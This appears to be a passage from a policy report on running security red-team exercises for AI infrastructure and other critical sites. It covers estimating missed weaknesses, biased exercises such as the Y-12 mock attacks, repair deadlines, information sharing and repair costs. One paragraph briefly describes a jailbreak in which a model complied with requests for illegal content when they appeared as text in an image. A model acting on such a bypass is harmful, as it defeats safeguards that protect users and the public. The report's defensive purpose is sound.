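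The control group should record why each attempt failed. An attempt blocked by a defense is some evidence that the defense works, but a crashed tool or a missed deadline is no evidence about the defense. The team may also have found a weakness but run out of time to exploit it. Gekker and colleagues want red-team specifications to include rules for such cases. At a minimum, the weakness belongs in the findings, since a state could return to it next year.

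Automated tests can make far more attempts. In fuzzing, a program feeds huge numbers of varied inputs to a piece of software and watches how it behaves. *STADS* (2018) borrows a formula that ecologists use for undiscovered species:

chance that the next input reveals something new ≈ behaviors seen exactly once ÷ inputs tried

If a million inputs produce 20 behaviors that appear only once, the chance that the next input produces a new behavior is 20 in a million, so the tester can expect to try about 50,000 more inputs before finding one. When a fuzzing campaign has found no flaws, *STADS* uses that chance as an upper limit on the remaining risk. The limit covers only flaws the fuzzer can reach, so it excludes risks such as a bribed contractor.

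Granted access changes what a test measures. A red team that starts with an employee's account is testing only the second part of this product:

chance of loss = chance of entry × chance of success after entry

Suppose the team is given a contractor's account and reaches the login server in four out of five runs (80%). If a hostile state has a 5% chance of obtaining such an account within a year, the chance of loss is 4%; if it has a 60% chance, the chance of loss is 48%. The test result is the same in both cases, so the ministry needs other evidence about entry, such as past attempts to recruit the contractor's staff. The test can still fairly compare two designs for the inner defenses, because the unknown chance of entry is the same for both. The measured times may understate how long a real attack would take, because they start when the team receives the account and exclude the months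 a state might spend getting one.

### Estimating what two teams missed

A single team's list of weaknesses gives no hint of how many it missed. Two teams that work separately can provide one. Suppose the first finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds 10, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the weaknesses, its ten finds are a third of 30:

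estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

One team found 12 weaknesses and the other found 10, but 4 were the same, so together they found 18. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30, which leaves about 12 unseen. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals they catch again.

With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. A common correction, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies to lists of links between mathematical proofs, gives 13 × 11 ÷ 5 − 1, or about 28. The usual 95% range runs from the 18 already found to about 41. The result also depends on how the control group matches the two lists. If it fails to notice that both teams described the same faulty door in different words, the overlap falls to three and the uncorrected estimate rises to 40. If it wrongly merges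 two different faults, the overlap rises to five and the uncorrected estimate falls to 24. False findings also raise the estimate, because they lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap.

The most serious bias usually makes the estimate too low. The formula allows one team to be better than the other, but it assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams find the easy ones. Suppose a site has 10 easy weaknesses, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each team finds eight easy and four hard ones, or 12 in all, and the overlap is 6.8. The estimate is then 12 × 12 ÷ 6.8, or about 21, when the true total is 50. The teams have found about 17 between them, so officials would believe that four remain when there are 33. Nearly all of those 33 are the hard ones that the exercise was meant to uncover.

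*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that allow some bugs to be harder to find than others, but two lists are too few to tell the models apart. A control group with only two teams can instead separate the weaknesses a routine scan would have caught from the harder ones. Suppose each team's list includes five that a scan would have caught, and all four shared finds are among them. That leaves seven hard weaknesses on one list and five on the other, with none in common. The formula would then divide by zero, so the overlap gives no estimate of how many hard weaknesses remain. This is another reason to run the scans first and keep their findings out of the count.

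The opposite error can occur when the teams have different skills. If one team attacks software and the other attacks locks and fences, few of their findings will overlap even if each has found nearly everything in its own field, and the estimate will be too high. Both teams need the same objective and a similar mix of specialists, but they should not have trained together.

A control group can also plant flaws to measure directly how thorough a team's search is. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this method for software testers, and a variant in which reviewers leave the flaws they find in place to see whether the next team finds them too. If the control group plants 10 harmless flaws and the red team finds 6 of them, along with 12 real weaknesses, the 60% success rate suggests that there are 20 real weaknesses in all. This estimate is too low if the planted flaws are easier to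 find than the real ones, which is likely when the people planting them are short of time.

Spring (2023) raises a more basic objection in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, arguing that nobody can list all the vulnerabilities in modern software and that the supply is practically unlimited. Spring bases this on Rice's theorem, a mathematical result that rules out any general method for deciding how an arbitrary program will behave. If Spring is right, there is no true total for an estimate of 30 to match. Spring recommends putting effort into quick repairs and resilient systems instead of trying to find the last flaw.

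The argument is strongest for software as a whole. It is weaker against a count with narrow terms, such as the number of ways a team with one employee account could stop the referral service within 12 weeks. Even then, the estimate is more useful for deciding to keep looking, for example when it suggests 12 unseen weaknesses, than for deciding to stop when it reaches zero.

### Testing whether a weakness was obvious

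The ranking that defenders write down before an exercise guards against hindsight only if outsiders do the scoring. The test has five steps:

1. The defenders list the weaknesses they consider most damaging, in order. Each entry names a specific part and a specific loss, because a vague entry such as "supplier problems" would cover almost anything.
2. The control group locks the list away and decides what will count as obvious, for example anything in the top ten.
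3. After the exercise, the control group merges the defenders' list with the red team's findings and removes any sign of who contributed what.
4. Outsiders score every entry for the harm it could do, using a measure that officials chose in advance.
5. The control group looks up where the defenders had ranked the most damaging entries.

Suppose the five worst entries are numbers 1, 2, 6 and 17 on the ministry's list and one that the ministry did not list. Two of the five, number 17 and the unlisted one, were not obvious. That is some support for the claim that the worst weaknesses are often hidden, but the sample is tiny. At 95% confidence, two in five is compatible with a true share from 5% to 85%. If 20 similar exercises gave 40 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 30–50%. A government that wants to know how often the claim holds therefore has to use the same rules every time and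 pool the results.

The outsiders must score all the defenders' entries, including those the red team never attacked. Otherwise the test would cover only what the red team chose to look for, and a team that wants to impress its client will look for surprises. The outsiders should also not know which attacks succeeded, since a weakness tends to look more serious after someone has exploited it.

A simple attack can still be one that nobody expected. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better, which suggests that serious weaknesses don't require ingenious attacks. In one test, a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the same kind of request appeared as text on an image. The attack was very simple, but a defender who had concentrated on typed requests could easily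 have given images low priority.

Writing down expected results can also expose a bad test. In June 2003, Y-12 staged four mock attacks after computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them. The guards won all four, which would have looked like good security without the predictions. Instead, the site manager became suspicious and called for an inquiry, which found that two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) concluded that the results were unreliable.

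### How exercises go wrong

An exercise's narrow scope is easy to miss because every statement in the report can be true. Two months before the trespassers reached the uranium building, an assessment found that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this but pointed out that the assessment covered only the alarm system and left out other parts of the site's security, including the guards who had to respond. A conclusion about a whole site that rests on a test of one part is a sign of this problem.

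Another sign is a mismatch between the attacks in the exercise and the government's list of risks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the two for airport security in 2019. The Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios that went through its fast lanes for pre-approved passengers. Only one of the 30 scenarios that a TSA test program used in 2017 involved such a lane.

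Some gaps in an exercise are deliberate. In 2003, GAO reviewed 80 reports on mock attacks at nuclear plants. The official who had run the program said it had left out some of the capabilities officially assigned to the attackers, because using them would have let the attackers win too often and might have led to the program's cancellation. Safety and law are good reasons to exclude an attack, but expecting the defenders to lose is not, as Millennium Challenge 2002 also showed.

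Advance notice was another problem at those plants, which had up to 12 months to prepare. Of the 45 that strengthened their defenses or gave guards extra training, 10 (22%) lost at least one mock attack, compared with 19 (54%) of the 35 that used only their normal security. The plants were free to drop the extra protection afterward. The program official also told GAO that 52 of the first 55 exercises used more guards than the security plan provided, 80% more on average. If that is right, at least seven of the 35 plants counted as using normal security also had extra guards, and everyday security may have been worse than the 54% suggests.

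GAO found a large gap, although its comparison was not an experiment and the plants that prepared may have differed in other ways. An official can look for the same problem by comparing the staff rota during the exercise with an ordinary month's. A stronger check is to have someone else repeat the test. Airport screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the same covert tests as local TSA staff. TSA decided that its earlier results had probably been too high, partly because local staff had struggled to keep their tests secret. It then sent teams from headquarters to repeat some of the local tests and compare the detection rates.

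A team with too few resources tends to produce reassuring results, and Gekker and colleagues report that organizations frequently under-resource their teams. In 2020, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon had not assessed the resources each of its cyber red teams required. Signs that a team lacked resources include a low share of attack paths tried and a log in which most attempts end because time ran out.

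The red team's incentives can distort the result in either direction. A team that earns a bonus or publicity for a spectacular break-in may spend all 12 weeks on one and ignore ten duller weaknesses. Its report will describe the break-in in detail but include few failed attempts and no estimate of how likely the attack is. At the nuclear plants GAO studied, some of the mock attackers were guards or managers who had no training in attack and might have preferred the defenders to win. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by advisers to the Pentagon, describes a better attitude, in which red-teaming "is not a win or lose game" because the defenders are supposed to learn from it.

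Defenders who train for the test are harder to detect. Current and former guards told the inspector general that, going back to the mid-1980s, managers at Y-12 and neighboring sites had revealed which building and wall the attackers would target and swapped in the best-prepared guards. Some guards had reportedly taken the batteries out of the laser equipment that registers hits, or smeared mud on its sensors. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and the two employees whom witnesses named denied passing on secret details. Results that beat the predictions are one sign that defenders knew the plan. The control group can check by changing the target at the last minute, since defenders who have prepared for one wall will do noticeably worse at another.

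### Does red-teaming reduce harm?

Well-run exercises can be a poor investment if the organizations that hold them suffer as much damage as those that don't. There is very little public evidence on this. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies of which security measures are associated with fewer or less costly real incidents. Reducing the number of exposed systems ranked first, and installing security updates quickly ranked second. The review reports no results for red-teaming.

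The closest result comes from an IBM study of data breaches, in which having and testing an incident response plan was among the three factors associated with the largest cost reductions. But this is only a correlation, and such a test may be no more than a tabletop discussion.

None of the 18 studies in the review was a randomized trial, so the correlations they found can mislead. In one study, 69% of companies that required a second proof of identity at login paid a ransom after an attack, compared with 81% of the others. A login check has no obvious effect on whether a company can recover its files, so the likely explanation is that careful companies both require the check and prepare to recover their files. Companies that hire red teams are probably careful in other ways as well, and a simple comparison with other companies would wrongly attribute the benefits of those other precautions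 to the red team.

The lack of findings is not evidence that red-teaming fails. Researchers mostly study what they can measure from outside a company, such as outdated software on a public server, and a secret exercise leaves no such trace. The studies also mostly cover ordinary crime, while a red team for AI infrastructure is meant to prepare for hostile states, whose attacks are too rare to form a pattern in insurance claims.

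The Defense Science Board called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". It praised a Navy program that had searched for weaknesses in missile submarines since the early 1970s, with stable funding, access to the details and a senior official who could order changes. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) describes her time on US Central Command's red team in 2012–2013. The team doubted the command's assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Syria's government would soon fall. Both doubts proved justified, but the planners had no process for turning them into alternative plans. Two examples chosen by a former member can't show how often such teams are right, but they illustrate that a correct warning may prevent nothing if nobody acts on it, and the same is true of weaknesses that are found but not repaired.

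Gerber wants the Pentagon to study which kinds of red team work best and under what conditions. A government with 20 data centers could start by red-teaming ten, chosen at random, this year and the other ten next year. Twenty sites would be too few to measure the effect reliably by counting real attacks. If red-teaming cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%, a trial would need about 430 sites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The government could instead send a different team to all 20 sites at the end of the year, without notice, and compare how long the defenders in each group take to detect and remove it. This would show whether the first exercise had taught the defenders anything beyond how to pass it, though it would not prove that fewer real attacks succeed.

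## Turning findings into repairs

A red team that returns to a site after a year finds out whether anyone repaired the weaknesses the first team reported. In the US military, returning teams have sometimes found them unrepaired.

### Known weaknesses left open

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviews tests of American weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. One test team found that a program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Program officials said they had a solution but hadn't put it in place because of contractor error. Another team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified. GAO warns that its examples don't apply to every weapon, so they can't show how common the problem is.

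Some officials discounted their test results because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organizations and the NSA rejected this objection because a real attacker has far more time and money than the testers. A control group can avoid this dispute by having the owner agree in writing, before the test, what each piece of granted access stands in for.

Later reviews suggest that repairs remained slow. In 2020 the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) followed up on what military commands had done about red-team findings. The official tracker for that audit still lists four recommendations as open. One is for US Southern Command to rank the unrepaired vulnerabilities from red-team reports and fix the high-risk ones immediately.

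DoD OIG's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity* counted 330 open cybersecurity recommendations in September 2019. By August 2020, DoD OIG counted 459, some dating from 2011. These come from audits of every kind, and the total can rise simply because auditors recommend more, but nine years is a long time to leave a recommendation open. Oversight may also be getting weaker. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 have limited what the Pentagon's test office can oversee.

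Marking a finding as closed can hide a weakness that is still there. The Pentagon's chief cyber adviser had closed the task of assessing weapon systems, and in 2017 GAO recommended that the criteria for closing a task reflect whether anyone had carried it out. By that standard, a red-team finding stays open until a retest shows that the repair works.

### Deadlines and retests

Gekker and colleagues want red-team specifications to set repair deadlines by severity, such as two weeks for urgent vulnerabilities and four weeks for high-priority ones. They leave enforcement to company policy or regulation, so a government has to set the deadlines in its contracts or through its legal powers over companies.

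A two-week deadline is reasonable for a software change but impossible for a transformer that takes a year to arrive. Each finding therefore needs two deadlines. The owner should have an interim measure in place by the first, such as a guard, a disconnected cable or a manual check, and have the permanent repair ready for retesting by the second.

Severity alone is a poor guide to the order of repairs when the same few engineers have to make them all. Suppose finding A adds 6 points of risk for every week it stays open and takes three weeks to fix, while finding B adds 4 points a week and takes one week. If the engineers start with A, the total risk is 6 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 34 points. If they start with B, it is 4 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 28, although A is more severe. The general rule is to start with the finding that has the highest ratio of weekly risk to repair time. Long lists of findings are becoming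 normal. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite Anthropic's report that its Mythos model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and describe hospitals and utilities racing to patch new flaws before attackers use them.

If the original attack succeeded four times in five and the repair did nothing, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Three failures in a retest are therefore good evidence that the repair changed something. The team should also try small variations of the attack, because a careless repair may block only one file name or one stolen password and leave the method working. Someone who did not make the repair should run the retest and repeat it after the next major update.

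### Weaknesses the team didn't exploit

Gekker and colleagues want rules for unexploited weaknesses. These rules matter because test teams with little time take the easiest way in and leave the others. One team in GAO's review had only 41 hours with the system. Once the owner closes the easiest way in, an attacker will use the next easiest.

A workable way to rate a weakness that the red team did not fully exploit is to consider what stopped the team. If it ran out of time or had already reached its target another way, the weakness should get the same severity rating as if the attack had succeeded. If a defense stopped the team, the owner can lower the rating by one grade but has to keep testing that defense, because nothing else now blocks the attack. If the rules of engagement stopped the team, engineers can try the last step on a replica of the system.

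### When a patch is not enough

Some weaknesses come back because the design keeps producing them. Gekker and colleagues ask for criteria to recognize these cases without setting any. Four signs would justify a redesign:

- The same kind of weakness turns up at several sites, or returns after a patch.
- The repair works only if no employee ever makes a mistake.
- Attackers exploit a feature that the system needs in order to work.
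- So many other parts depend on the faulty one that nobody can safely change it.

The secure inference data center that RAND proposed in August 2026 is an example of redesign. Model weights on an ordinary server are exposed to every flaw in the software around them, and patching one leaves the others. RAND's design divides the data center into strictly separated parts and joins them with one-way data diodes. For the most critical parts, it uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification. In the invented hospital referral service, letters could enter through one diode and the model's decisions could leave through another. An intruder who took over the machine that receives letters would have no return path for copying anything out.

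RAND says that proven technology is enough to build such a center today, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. But the limits on connectivity, software changes and physical access would restrict what the system can do and slow updates and repairs. The referral model couldn't look up a patient's record in another system. If a new disease changed which letters were urgent, doctors would have to wait for an approved replacement model. Technicians would need longer to swap a failed part. A general-purpose assistant that searches the web couldn't work under these limits.

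The design is also limited to protecting a trained model against theft and tampering. It would not prevent somebody from corrupting the model during training, or keep the system running if the cooling water stopped. According to IAPS, building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. A redesign will therefore mostly benefit new data centers, and existing ones may need interim measures for years.

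### Who may know about a weakness

A report on a country's weak points could save an adversary years of work, but companies can't repair weaknesses that nobody tells them about. GAO found good reasons for secrecy, including decades of espionage against defense contractors. It also found that the Pentagon typically classified weaknesses in weapons already in service as top secret or higher, which kept the information from people who needed it. Officials in charge of one heavily connected weapon couldn't learn about weaknesses in the systems it relied on connecting to. Some operators and defenders had no clearance to read about threats and vulnerabilities, and some Navy ships had nowhere to store the documents. Experts told GAO that designers could reuse flawed designs in new weapons because they didn't know about the problems those designs had caused in old ones.

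| Method | Who learns of the weakness | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full classification | Officials and company staff with clearances | Few copies for a spy to steal | A supplier or water utility may have nobody who can read the finding |
| Anonymized lessons | Anyone with similar equipment | Other sites can check themselves | Readers can guess the source if few companies took part |
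| Information-sharing center | Member companies and the government | Warnings travel quickly in both directions | The center becomes a target, and non-members hear nothing |

A government can divide a finding into three parts for different audiences. It keeps the full attack sequence classified. It tells the owner of the faulty part what is wrong, what to change and how to check the result, but nothing about other sites. Everyone else gets a general lesson, normally after the first site has passed its retest. If many sites use the same faulty product, waiting for that retest protects one site but leaves the others exposed, so the government should issue the warning as soon as an interim measure exists.

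Information-sharing centers already serve finance, energy and health care. Gekker and colleagues propose one for AI, which would also collect reports of near misses. Information sharing came second in importance in their ranking. They think speed matters more in AI than elsewhere, because a vulnerability may be irrelevant within months. They would give members different levels of access, protect honest reports from legal liability and guard the center itself, since it would be a valuable target.

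However, voluntary reporting can leave governments unaware of breaches. IAPS notes that most AI companies had no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. A company is badly placed to make that judgment alone, since it can't see what intelligence agencies know about the attacker.

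The United States has planned such a center since July 2025, when President Trump's AI Action Plan called on the Department of Homeland Security to create it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first not tied to a single sector. In February 2026 a senior official said that the administration wanted to "get that relationship right" with industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) adds that talks were continuing and that the official knew of no completion date. In July, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the government was launching a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities. This group would do at least part of the center's job.

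Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for a "fusion center" for AI threats. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, describes an exchange for AI security findings that an industry alliance announced in August. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the IT industry's existing center, favors using existing centers over creating a new one. Existing centers can start at once with members who already know each other, but each serves one industry, and a fault in a data center's cooling may involve a cloud company, an equipment maker and a water utility. A government with an urgent finding shouldn't wait for any of these bodies, and can telephone the affected companies.

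### Protect, double up, recover or accept

An owner can respond to a finding by protecting the weak part, keeping spare capacity, preparing to recover faster or accepting the risk. Suppose the red team finds that one pumping station supplies cooling water to one of the referral service's two data centers. If the station failed, the service would lose half its capacity for 30 days, or 15 capacity-days. The ministry values a capacity-day at $2 million and guesses that the station has a 5% chance of failing each year.

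| Response | Effect | Yearly cost | Expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | None | $0 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Protect the station | Chance falls from 5% to 2% | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Keep spare computers elsewhere | Loss falls to 1 capacity-day | $1.0 million | $0.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Store a spare pump and train a repair crew | Outage falls to 6 days | $0.2 million | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |

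The spare pump is the best single choice. Once the ministry has it, protecting the station as well would cost $600,000 and save only another $180,000 a year, so the ministry should accept the remaining risk.

The 5% is a guess, but the choice doesn't depend much on it. The pump is the best option if the chance of failure is between about 0.8% and 20% a year. Above 20%, which is conceivable in wartime, the spare computers are better. No recovery can undo theft, so the choice there is mainly between protecting against it and accepting the risk, and protection can be very burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that keeping research ideas from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, and they leave it to each organization to decide which ideas are worth that.

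Accepting a risk is a legitimate decision if somebody makes it openly. The record should state who accepted the risk and when the decision expires. That person should answer for any harm that results. A contractor that would lose only a month's fees, for example, can't accept a risk that would mainly harm patients.

### Who pays

In the pumping example, the spare pump and crew cost $200,000 a year and save $1.2 million. Suppose $20,000 of that saving goes to the water utility, as sales it doesn't lose, and $150,000 to the company that owns the data center. The rest goes to hospitals and patients. The utility won't buy the pump, and even if the two companies shared the cost, they would together lose $30,000 a year. IAPS argues more generally that private firms are likely to underinvest in security because they don't bear a breach's full cost to society.

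If the government paid for every repair, companies would learn to leave weaknesses for the red team to find at public expense. It would be fairer to split the cost the same way as responsibility for defense. A company would pay to fix anything a criminal gang could exploit, such as a default password, and the government would share the cost of defenses needed only against hostile states. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could protect themselves against highly sophisticated attackers in two to three years with private money. Withstanding the most capable states would take at least five years and need active government support.

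Governments could share the cost of repairs through direct funding, tax incentives and promises to buy from companies that reach a verified level of security. A minimum standard for every company would also help, since careful companies would no longer have higher costs than careless competitors. For a small utility with few technical staff, a grant is more useful than a tax incentive, and an engineer on loan may be more useful than either. When several customers depend on one supplier, they can divide the bill in proportion to what each would lose in an attack.

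Negotiations over who pays for a repair can easily outlast a two-week deadline. The government should therefore keep a small fund to pay for urgent repairs at once and recover the companies' share later.

### A sample record

The record below follows one invented finding from the live test of the referral service.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | No. 7: the spare login service can fail together with the main one |
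| Discovery | March 3, week nine of the live test. The red team started with an ordinary contractor account (granted access). |
| Weakness | The spare copies its list of users from the main service every 15 minutes, including deletions. |
| Evidence | The team deleted one test user from the main service, and the spare deleted it 12 minutes later. The rules of engagement barred the team from deleting real users. Engineers emptied the full list on a replica, and both services stopped. |
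| Possible loss | The whole referral service for eight days (8 capacity-days) |
| Defenders' earlier ranking | Not on their list |
| Severity and deadline | Urgent: March 17 |
| People responsible | The contractor's head of operations makes the repair. A named ministry official checks it. |
| Interim measure | From March 4, the spare ignores deletions, and staff remove former employees by hand. |
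| First repair | March 14: the spare keeps seven daily copies of the list. |
| First retest | March 16: the repair failed. The team used the contractor's maintenance account to delete the copies too. |
| Second repair | March 27: the copies move to a machine with different administrators. |
| Second retest | March 30: three attempts failed, including one new variation. Staff restored the login service from a copy in five hours. |
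| Status | Closed March 30, 13 days late. The interim measure stayed in place throughout. |
| Cost | $75,000. The contractor paid $15,000 for the first repair, and the ministry paid the rest. |
| Who may read what | Five named officials can read the full record. The contractor has the weakness, the repairs and the retest results. Other ministries received one question: "Can the service you are replacing empty your spare?" |
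| Remaining risk | An attacker who controls both groups of administrators could still stop the service. The deputy minister accepted this risk until September 30. |
| Next retest | After the next major update, or on September 30 if that comes first |
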